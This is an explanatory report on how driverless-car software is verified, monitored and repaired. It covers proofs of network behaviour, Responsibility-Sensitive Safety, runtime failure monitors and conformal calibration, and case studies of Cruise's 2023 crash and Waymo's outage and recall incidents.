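$$\text{braking} = \max(0,\; 2 - 0.1\,g + 0.2\,c)$$

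Here $g$ is the gap to the car ahead in metres and $c$ is the closing speed in metres per second. Suppose both are between 5 and 10. Braking is weakest with the largest gap and the lowest closing speed, which gives $2 - 1 + 1 = 2$. It is strongest with the smallest gap and the highest closing speed, which gives 3.5. These two calculations prove that braking stays between 2 and 3.5 for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

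Proving exactly how a neural network behaves takes much more computation as the network grows. If each neuron either outputs zero or passes its sum on, the proof may have to consider every combination, and 50 neurons have about $10^{15}$. Calculating limits on the neurons' outputs one layer at a time is much faster, but the limits grow looser at each layer and may end up too wide to be useful. O'Kelly and colleagues wrote in 2018 that verification methods did not scale to the best networks of the time. In 2023, Feng and colleagues still saw several major challenges for formal methods.

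Even with unlimited computing power, engineers would still have to define the inputs that a proof covers. To prove that a car brakes whenever a pedestrian is in the image ahead, they would need a precise description of which images show a pedestrian. Even a small colour image consists of more than 100,000 numbers, and nobody has a formula for which combinations of them show a pedestrian, who can be any size, wear anything, and stand half hidden behind a van in the rain. A program that could reliably decide whether an image shows a pedestrian would already be the perfect detector that the engineers are trying to verify.

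Researchers have therefore mostly proved something narrower, that the network's answer stays the same when an image changes very slightly. They start from one image with a pedestrian in it and consider all the images in which each pixel value differs by no more than, say, 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. There are a huge number of these images, but they all look identical to a person. If a pedestrian in a white shirt moves sideways by one pixel against a dark road, some pixel values change by 200, and the proof no longer applies. O'Kelly and colleagues add that many realistic changes to a scene should change the answer, so a proof that it stays the same would be of little use.

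Verification suits planners like Waymo's better, because their inputs include positions and speeds. "A pedestrian between 5 and 20 metres ahead" is easy to write as a range of numbers. But the proof then covers only pedestrians that the perception system has already detected.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers can prove properties of the car's movements instead of analysing the network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They concede that absolute safety is impossible, since a car boxed in by others can't stop one of them from hitting it. RSS instead defines careful driving through rules that a computer can check, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

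To obey it, a car has to keep at least this distance from the one ahead:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\max})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a_{\max}$ throughout its response time and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The plus sign means that the distance is zero if the sum is negative.

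Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and $a_{\max} = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ metres per second squared. The rear car travels 12.75 metres before it starts braking, reaching 26 metres per second, and then needs another 84.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 39.1 metres, so the safe distance is $12.75 + 84.5 - 39.1$, or about 58 metres.

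A car that is further back than this may drive as it likes within its acceleration and braking limits. Once the gap becomes too small, it must make the RSS "proper response", which here means braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder, starting within the response time. If it does so and the assumptions hold, it can't hit the car ahead. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes this guarantee as a mathematical theorem. It holds regardless of how the policy works, so it can apply to a learned policy if the car checks the policy's proposed actions against the rule.

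*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that the guarantee is only that the car won't cause a crash, and that it may still be in one. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) says there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules. On real roads, many don't, and the following-distance rule doesn't prevent the most common rear-end crash in Teoh and colleagues' study, in which another driver hits a Waymo from behind.

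Deciding who caused a crash can also be hard. O'Kelly and colleagues describe a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry behind it. Whether the car should do this depends on how much danger it creates for others, and the researchers argue that no set of rules can fully settle such questions.

### How the guarantee can fail

The 58-metre safe distance depends on numbers that someone has to choose. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe distance is 66 metres. A car following at 58 metres could then hit the front car at about 18 mph, even though it obeyed the rule throughout. A front car that crashes into a wall stops faster than any brakes would allow.

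More cautious numbers require longer gaps, and the 58-metre gap is long enough to encourage other drivers to move into it. Each time they do, the car has to brake. Assuming that the rear car will always brake at 6 metres per second squared reduces the gap to 30 metres, but the guarantee then fails on any road too slippery for that braking. The 2017 paper accepts this tension and requires that the rules not make the car so defensive that it confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

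The theorem also assumes that the gap and both speeds are known. If the car overestimates the front car's speed by 2 metres per second, it will accept a gap 6 metres too short. Under Warner and colleagues' noise specification, the typical error in distance at 58 metres is about 2 metres, which an engineer could cover with a slightly longer gap. A longer gap doesn't help if the car fails to detect the front car, because it then can't apply the rule.

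RSS also simplifies the road by measuring positions along and across a lane and leaving out the road's actual shape, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains. This simplification makes the proof manageable. O'Kelly and colleagues note that no algorithm can verify every case in general for systems that combine continuous movement with discrete decisions, as cars do.

### Which failures each method could anticipate

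The methods differ most clearly when applied to particular failures:

| Failure | Simulated tests | Proof about the network | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a car ahead that brakes suddenly | Can find it and estimate how often it happens, if the traffic model is right | Possible for a small planner that receives positions and speeds | Rules it out, if the car detects the vehicle and the braking limits are right |
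| Getting stuck in a roundabout | Found it in Autoware.Universe | Very difficult, since it develops over many decisions | Doesn't address it, because stopping there breaks no distance rule |
| Ignoring a visible pedestrian | Only if the simulated images are realistic enough | No usable definition of the inputs | Only if a separate system detects the pedestrian |
| Meeting an object nobody thought to simulate | Cannot find it | Covers it only if it falls within the defined inputs | Works only if the car detects it as an obstacle and its rules cover how it moves |

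For a modular system, a developer can test the planner with exact positions, as Liu and colleagues did, and test perception separately on real recordings. A pure end-to-end policy has no list of detected objects that a tester could replace with the true one, so the simulator has to produce convincing images for every test. For the same reason, the policy doesn't supply the distances and speeds that RSS needs. To get the RSS guarantee, a developer has to add a second perception system to measure them, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that system is.

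## Can a car recognise that it is failing and stop safely?

Testing can't find every failure, so a driverless car also has to detect failures as they happen and limit the harm. A runtime monitor is software that checks the policy while the car is driving and raises an alarm when the policy seems likely to fail. The monitors in recent driving experiments detect many failures, but they miss many others and raise far too many false alarms for a car to brake hard at each one. Even a correct alarm helps only if the car then responds safely, and stopping isn't always safe.

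### How a monitor can recognise a failure

One method is to train several copies of a network from different random starting points and compare their plans. The copies usually agree in familiar scenes and differ in scenes that the training data covered poorly. The positions planned by five copies might be within 20 centimetres of each other on an ordinary street, but up to three metres apart at a flooded junction. Monte Carlo dropout is a similar method that requires training only one network, which is run several times with different parts randomly switched off.

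*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reported that such ensembles caught most misbehaviours in simulation without any false alarms. The dropout version did much less well in a later test. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to predict when a planner called UniAD would produce a path leading to a collision. Its AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, was 0.64 on real recordings and 0.50, no better than guessing, in simulation. Copies trained on the same data can also share a blind spot and agree on a bad plan.

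Another method, out-of-distribution detection, measures how unusual a scene is compared with the training data. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested it on another planner, VAD, in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. It was practically useless there, scoring 0.50 with features from the front camera and 0.53 with the planner's overhead view. It did better on a network that maps lanes, scoring up to 0.73.

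Unusual scenes aren't necessarily dangerous. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the pole's mass. On average, the network still kept the pole upright. Policies also sometimes fail in scenes that look ordinary.

A car can also check its sensors against each other. If the lidar measures a solid object 15 metres ahead and the camera software reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down without knowing which. This check can't reveal an object that every sensor misses. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data and its flow through the system as well as the network's outputs.

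The most successful monitors are networks trained on the policy's past failures. Xiong and colleagues' best version uses the planner's internal features and the distance between the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. It scored about 0.90 on four planners. Advani and colleagues found that a monitor may not need the internal features. For VAD, a monitor using the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path scored 0.90, compared with 0.84 for one using the internal features, and combining the two sets of inputs brought no clear gain. An outside company could therefore build a useful monitor without access to the network's internal features.

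High scores can be misleading, though. When Advani and colleagues predicted whether VAD would head in the wrong direction, the navigation command alone scored almost 0.80, because most such errors happen in turns. An alarm at every turn would not be useful, since the car still has to turn, and among sharp turns every monitor performed close to chance.

### Setting the alarm level with conformal prediction

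A monitor's score of 0.7 doesn't have to mean a 70% chance of failure. *AutoAgent0* (2026), for example, describes a driving monitor whose score is a heuristic, not a calibrated probability. Conformal prediction can turn such a score into an alarm with a known miss rate. The steps, in a version close to the one for robots in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), are:

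1. Collect failures that played no part in the monitor's training, and note the score the monitor gave before each one. Suppose there are 99.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate, such as 10%.
3. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest, and set the alarm level at the tenth lowest.
4. Raise the alarm whenever a new score reaches that level.

If the next failure is ranked by score with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The monitor misses it only if it lands in the lowest ten, so the chance of a miss is 10%. With $N$ old failures and a target miss rate $\epsilon$, the alarm level is the $\lfloor \epsilon(N+1) \rfloor$-th lowest of their scores.

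This method works for any monitor, regardless of how its network operates, but calibrating it requires examples of failures. A 10% target requires at least nine, and a 1% target at least 99. If serious failures happen once per million miles, collecting 99 takes about 99 million miles, and the policy has to stay the same throughout. Developers can use simulated or minor failures instead, but then the guarantee covers only failures of that kind.

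Conformal calibration also puts no limit on false alarms. If the monitor's scores were random numbers, the same four steps would still give a 10% miss rate, because the alarm would sound 90% of the time. And the 10% is an average over all failures, so if 5% of failures involve pedestrians, a monitor could miss every one of those and still meet its target.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new failure comes from the same mix as the old ones, so their order carries no information. Suppose all 99 failures happened on dry roads, and snow lowers the monitor's scores enough that it misses 40% of failures there. If it misses 10% on dry roads and a fifth of failures happen in snow, the overall miss rate is 16%. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) reports a miss rate within the promised limit for simulated aircraft, with alarms a quarter of a second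 before failure, but that result doesn't cover flights in different conditions.

Adaptive conformal prediction corrects itself as conditions change. At each step, the monitor predicts a range for some quantity, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and later checks whether the true value fell inside. It then updates its target error rate:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

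Here $\delta$ is the error rate the engineers want, $\delta_t$ is the monitor's current target rate, and $e_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With Lin and colleagues' settings, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, each error lowers the target by 0.0045, which widens the next range. Each success raises the target by 0.0005.

Over a long enough period, the error rate approaches 10% whatever the conditions. With these settings, the gap between the error rate and 10% is at most $181/T$ after $T$ predictions. At ten predictions a second, this bound takes about half an hour to fall to one percentage point. Over 30 seconds, it still allows an error rate of 70%, so the errors could all come in the first half-minute of a snowstorm.

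Lin and colleagues tested these methods on simulated cars. With ordinary conformal prediction set for 90% reliability, the monitor for a small race car in a corridor detected 66% of safety violations in familiar conditions and 56% when five of its 21 lidar beams were missing. The 90% applies to distance predictions across all moments, and very few of those moments involve a collision, so a monitor can meet that target and still miss a third of the collisions. The adaptive version, combined with retraining on its own errors, detected more violations than the alternatives in nearly every test. But the researchers assumed that the monitor had the exact position of every obstacle.

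### Missed failures and false alarms in driving experiments

Xiong and colleagues ran their monitor on about 50 minutes of real recordings. They counted a failure whenever the planner's path would have come within a metre of another road user in the next three seconds. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 162 hours of everyday driving with driver-assistance systems to try to predict when the driver would take over.

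| Experiment | False alarms | Share caught | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | One every 2 minutes | 34–54% | Up to 3 seconds |
| Same monitor, set to be more sensitive | One every 30 seconds | 71–84% | Up to 3 seconds |
| Wang and colleagues | One per hour | 28% | Median 3 seconds |
| Same task, with the driver's actions hidden | One per hour | At most 2% | At least 1 second |

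Some of these warnings came too late to use, but Xiong and colleagues counted a failure as caught even if the warning came after the dangerous stretch had begun. Their planners also produced a new dangerous path every 26 to 45 seconds, far more often than real cars crash. The test was open-loop, so it doesn't show how many of these paths the planners would have corrected.

The drop from 28% to 2% in the BATON results matters more for driverless cars because most of the successful predictions relied on the driver's braking or steering, which had often begun before the system switched off. A driverless car has no driver inputs to use. However, takeovers, like disengagement rates, are only a rough stand-in for failures.

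### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

Advani and colleagues' best monitor for the VAD planner was tested by having it flag the riskiest fifth of scenes. Going by their published rates, about 89% of the flagged scenes were failures, and the monitor caught 57% of all failures. These results are less impressive than they look because the definition of failure covered 31% of all scenes, including many in which the planner simply chose a different speed from the human driver's.

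Suppose that a driverless car makes one serious error per 100,000 miles. At 25 miles per hour, that is one error in 4,000 hours, or in 4.8 million stretches of three seconds. A monitor catches 90% of these errors and raises a false alarm in only one safe stretch out of 10,000. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 4{,}800{,}000 \times 0.0001} = \frac{0.9}{480.9} \approx 0.2\%$$

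About 533 of every 534 alarms from this imaginary monitor would be false, even though it raises only one false alarm for every 250 from Xiong and colleagues' monitor at its stricter setting. For half its alarms to be real, it could raise only one false alarm in about six months of continuous driving.

If the car braked hard at every alarm, it would make 533 unnecessary emergency stops for each error the monitor caught. If one in 500 of those stops led another driver to hit the car from behind, the stops would cause about one crash for each error caught, though most would probably be milder than the crashes those errors could have caused. A car can respond more gently to a weak alarm, by slowing down a little or leaving a longer gap, and brake hard only when a second sensor confirms the alarm.

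### What the car does next

*Argus* (2025) checks every path a learned policy proposes and, when it finds a hazard, switches to a simpler controller based on a standard car-following formula until the danger has passed. AutoAgent0 brakes if it can't find a feasible path, much as a car with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety brakes when the gap ahead becomes too short.

In Xiong and colleagues' simulator, braking to a standstill when the monitor raised an alarm reduced UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. A simple rule that braked when the planned path overlapped another road user's predicted path reduced it to 33.3%. Nearly every scenario was dangerous by design, so unnecessary braking carried almost no penalty. The monitor helped least when another vehicle approached head-on, and the car still collided in 55.6% of those runs.

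Three seconds' warning is often enough to stop in a city but not on a motorway. If a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops from 25 miles per hour in about 2.4 seconds. From 65 miles per hour, it is still travelling at about 31 miles per hour after three seconds.

Braking in lane is the simplest way to reach a minimal risk condition, since the car needs little information beyond what is behind it. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but the car has to find a free space, check for cyclists and steer across a lane, possibly with the same faulty sensors that triggered the fallback. A fallback that needs more perception is therefore less dependable when perception has failed.

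In remote assistance, a worker in an operations centre views the surroundings of a stopped or slow-moving car and answers a question, such as whether it may cross a junction. The car still controls its own steering and brakes.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. The car stopped, but then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet, according to *cruise report*, Luu's notes on the investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. She was seriously hurt.

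Cruise also hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent identified three errors, as reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position, so it carried on instead of making an emergency stop.

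After a scrape with another car, pulling over is usually sensible because it clears the lane. In this case it caused further injury, because the software had misjudged the collision. A monitor for unusual scenes might have raised an alarm, but that wouldn't have helped if the car still responded by pulling over. A more cautious rule would keep the car still after any collision in which it can't locate every person nearby, until a human has checked. This would block the lane, but that is a small harm compared with the risk of driving over someone.

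The evidence is limited because Cruise commissioned both investigations and the public version of Exponent's report is redacted. Koopman (2024), who notes the redaction, relies on both investigations to analyse the crash. According to Cruise, California's motor vehicle department suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, stating in part that the company had failed to disclose the second movement when they met the morning after the crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned and the company laid off 24% of its employees.

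### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to cross. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) says that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in groups. The company doesn't say how many cars got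 stuck or for how long.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. A simple model with invented numbers shows how such a precaution can fail. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and its remote staff can answer 300 requests an hour. On an ordinary day each car sends one request every ten hours, so the staff receive 100 an hour and answer almost immediately. In a power cut each moving car sends one request an hour. The queue grows until 700 cars are waiting and the 300 still moving send only as many requests as the staff can answer. Each car then waits about two hours and twenty minutes for an answer.

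Requests per moving car rose tenfold, but the number of stuck cars rose from almost none to 700. The staff could have kept up if each car had sent one request every four hours.

For a single car, waiting at a junction with no working traffic lights is a cautious choice that delays a few people. If each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of being stopped at any moment, for unrelated reasons, about ten will be stopped at once, and almost never more than 30. A power cut gives all the cars the same reason to stop at once, often on the same main roads, where they can hold up fire engines and each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Remote staff who treat each car separately may struggle, because they may need to move one car before another can leave.

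A stop that is safe for one car can therefore be unsafe when a whole fleet does it, and tests of a single car won't reveal the problem. An operator could test for it by simulating a citywide power cut with the whole fleet and the actual number of remote staff.

Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about regional power outages so that they cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queue for human checks, but fewer crossings will be checked, so the policy has to be right more often on its own. Hiring enough staff for the worst day would keep the checks, but most of those staff would be idle on other days.

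Other emergencies could remove remote help altogether. *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) quotes Koopman as arguing that regulators should now require proof that Waymo's cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the mobile network along with the power, so the cars could not ask for confirmation or receive an instruction to park. Each car would then have to choose a place to stop by itself, without knowing where the others had stopped.

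## Can a deployed fleet's failures be explained and kept from recurring?

In 2026, Waymo tried to find out why its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes and to stop it from happening again. It recalled the cars, updated their software and sent them back to the freeways, but they drove into closed lanes again that autumn.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed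 lane and entered active construction. These counts come from Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A passenger on one ride through a construction zone that month told CBS News that he saw warning signs and flashing lights, and that the car sped up.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo owns the cars and can send them new software, so nobody had to take them to a garage.

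In the recall report, Waymo described the defect as giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first fault could occur even when the software detects the construction zone, for example if it treats a fast vehicle behind as the greater danger. Waymo left the form's "cause" field blank, so outsiders can't tell which fault led to which event.

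Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in the version it sent to NHTSA on 17 June, but gave more detail in the amended version of 2 July. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it kept cars out of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. All the cars had the update by 29 June. Waymo told NHTSA that freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

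*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo says none caused a collision or injury. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco briefly used the shoulder while trying to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

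California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other cities the same day, a spokesperson told the Associated Press (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. On 19 November it filed a new recall of 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. At the end of the month it was still working on a repair, and the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

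### Whether the June repair helped

The autumn incidents show that the repair was incomplete, but it may still have helped. Waymo reported 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the cars drove equally far on freeways in both periods and the events were independent, the true autumn rate could have been anywhere from about a third to twice the spring rate. If they drove three times as far in the autumn, the observed rate per mile fell by 72%. Waymo had expanded its freeway service to Miami and Austin by then, so its freeway mileage had probably increased. To judge the repair, outsiders would need that mileage or, better, the number of closures the cars passed.

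The new recall counts incidents from 1 October, 14 weeks after the cars began returning to freeways. If the cars entered no closed lanes in those weeks, the June repair may have worked at first, and a later software release may have undone part of it. Waymo has already issued one recall for a fault that a software update caused.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too early. Waymo gave an unusually clear explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school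 bus as blocking it, and the older feature made the car move.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and sent corrected software to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. They could trace the failure to two components, which would have been much harder in a pure end-to-end network.

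Waymo's explanation implied that the new software would stop the incidents, but they continued. Austin's school district reported a violation on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026.

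The mechanism Waymo found was probably real but not the only one. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, but schools in Austin and Atlanta documented 25 violations, though not every violation leads to a citation. No repair to the prediction software would have prevented one failure in January 2026. A car stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*.

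### Floods and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio. A better detector wouldn't have helped, because the car had already detected the hazard. It should have stopped instead of only slowing down, as would be reasonable for a puddle.

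Waymo recalled 3,791 cars over this fault (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). As an interim remedy, it kept the cars off fast roads where and when the flood risk was high. NHTSA told Waymo it still had to describe a proper remedy. The restrictions work only if Waymo can predict where water will collect, and in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. *California to Waymo* (2026), in the trucking publication Land Line, also lists flooding among the recent problems in California but gives no details.

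The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November followed a crash on 8 May. An officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filing by the car-news site AutoSpies.

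One possible cause is limited memory. The research network that Baniodeh and colleagues trained at Waymo receives only five seconds of history. If the software in Waymo's cars has a similar limit, an officer who is hidden for longer disappears from its input. This is a guess, but engineers could test it by hiding a simulated officer for two, four, six and eight seconds. If it is right, the failures should begin with the six-second trial.

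On 6 November, Waymo finished updating how its cars respond to hand signals, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. On the same day, the car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were running a "traffic break", in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave across all the lanes to slow everyone behind them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed back because the police clearly didn't want to be passed. The freeway incident shows that software can handle an officer's raised hand and still mishandle another way of giving the same instruction. It doesn't show that the update failed, because the update was for junctions.

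| Failure | Foreseeable? | Cause found? | Did the repair hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Yes, especially after April | Waymo named two faults but didn't match them to events | No, 11 incidents followed |
| Passing school buses | The situation was, but the interaction between features was harder to foresee | Yes, for some incidents | Not fully, though Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 |
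| Entering floodwater | Yes | Partly, since the car detected the water but didn't stop | Restrictions only, and cars entered flooded streets in May |
| Forgetting an officer's signal | Yes, since traffic often blocks the view | Partly, since the failure began when the car lost sight of the officer | Too early to tell |

Roadworks, school buses, floods and police officers all appear in ordinary driving manuals, so these failures came from known hazards rather than from the long tail of situations too rare to repeat. Waymo could have tested every new release on the same set of school-bus encounters. If the August release failed in one encounter out of 20, for example, a test of about 60 varied simulated encounters would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

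### Why one fault reaches many cars

Suppose 100 cars pass each of 100 lane closures. If the drivers are human and each has an independent 1% chance of misreading a closure, there will be about 100 incursions, spread fairly evenly across the closures. Now suppose that every car runs the same policy, which misreads one closure in 100. The expected total is still 100, but all the incursions happen at the same closure. Road workers may be able to avoid one stray car, but a series of them is much more dangerous.

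Real cars arrive at different moments and in different traffic, so they won't all make the same mistake. Still, Waymo's 13 spring events fell on only three dates. If the events had been independent and spread at random over the 38 days, the chance of them falling on so few dates would have been less than one in a billion. If Waymo's restrictions had left only 15 days of freeway driving, the chance would still have been less than one in two million.

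A single reported failure in a large fleet often means there are others. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo's behaviour around school buses after one incident. It judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Shared software also spreads repairs quickly. In June, Waymo updated 3,871 cars in under two weeks, whereas when a human driver learns from a near miss, other drivers don't. But harmful updates spread the same way, as the August 2025 release did.

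### How a fleet can have few injuries and keep failing

The California DMV's decision to bar Waymo from freeways is compatible with two claims in the company's favor. Waymo's defenders can cite an 82% reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* also reports that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling.

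Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it wouldn't count an injury in a closed freeway lane. Including freeways might not change the comparison much, because these failures are rare relative to the distance the fleet drives. At its recent pace, the fleet drives about 22 million miles and has about 15 injury crashes every 40 days. If all 11 autumn incidents had injured someone, the rate would have risen from 0.67 to about 1.2 injury crashes per million miles, still far below the human benchmark of 3.77.

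A fleet's average injury rate can therefore stay low while one group of people faces a serious danger. A road worker would want to know how often a car passing a lane closure enters the closed lane, and how often someone gets hurt when it does. Eleven incidents without a collision are weak evidence on the second question. Even if they were independent, the chance of a collision in each could have been as high as 24%.

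Failures that injure no one are still useful evidence. A company that investigates only after injuries would have learned nothing from the seven cars that drove between the cones, because they hit no one.

### Reading a network's internal predictions

The "and/or" in Waymo's recall report leaves open whether the software failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and drove in anyway. Researchers are developing ways to answer such questions by examining the network itself.

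Jeon and colleagues tested whether driving models internally predict where nearby vehicles will go, and whether those predictions affect the car's plan. They studied one policy trained by imitation, another trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, a model that forecasts the movements of several vehicles. All three used scenes from Waymo's public dataset.

The researchers' main tool was a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input. They froze each trained model, divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres across, and trained probes to predict which square a nearby vehicle would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. For comparison, they trained other probes on the model's raw inputs. If a probe does better with the internal numbers, those numbers contain information about the vehicle's future position that is hard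 to extract directly from the inputs.

The imitation policy's internal predictions improved with more training data up to about 10,000 scenes, then levelled off. With more data, both policies gave less weight to irrelevant distant vehicles, but they still didn't clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away.

The policies were also tested with every other vehicle removed from the scenes. They left the road more often, even though driving should have been easier. They had apparently learned to rely on other vehicles as a cue for where to drive, a form of causal confusion. The effect was smaller in policies trained on more data.

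Before a collision, the imitation policy's internal signal for the other vehicle stayed weak and scattered until the last second, which is too late to stop even at 25 miles per hour. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, though there were far fewer of its collisions to analyse.

This late signal could explain the crashes, but the comparison doesn't show that it predicts them. Jeon and colleagues compared the moments before a crash with the average over whole drives, most of which are uneventful. The signal might come just as late in near misses, so researchers would have to compare crashes with near misses to test whether it predicts crashes.

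### Changing a prediction to see whether the plan follows

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Jeon and colleagues therefore changed the internal predictions and checked whether the car's plan changed too. They altered the numbers representing one other vehicle:

$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} w_l^{s}$$

Here $g_o$ is the network's internal description of vehicle $o$, and $w_l^{s}$ is the direction that the probe associates with the vehicle being in square $l$ at future time $s$. The formula averages these directions over the future times in $S$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and a second probe estimates the car's plan from a later layer.

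In some tests, the researchers moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the car's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for SMART, or about 62% overall.

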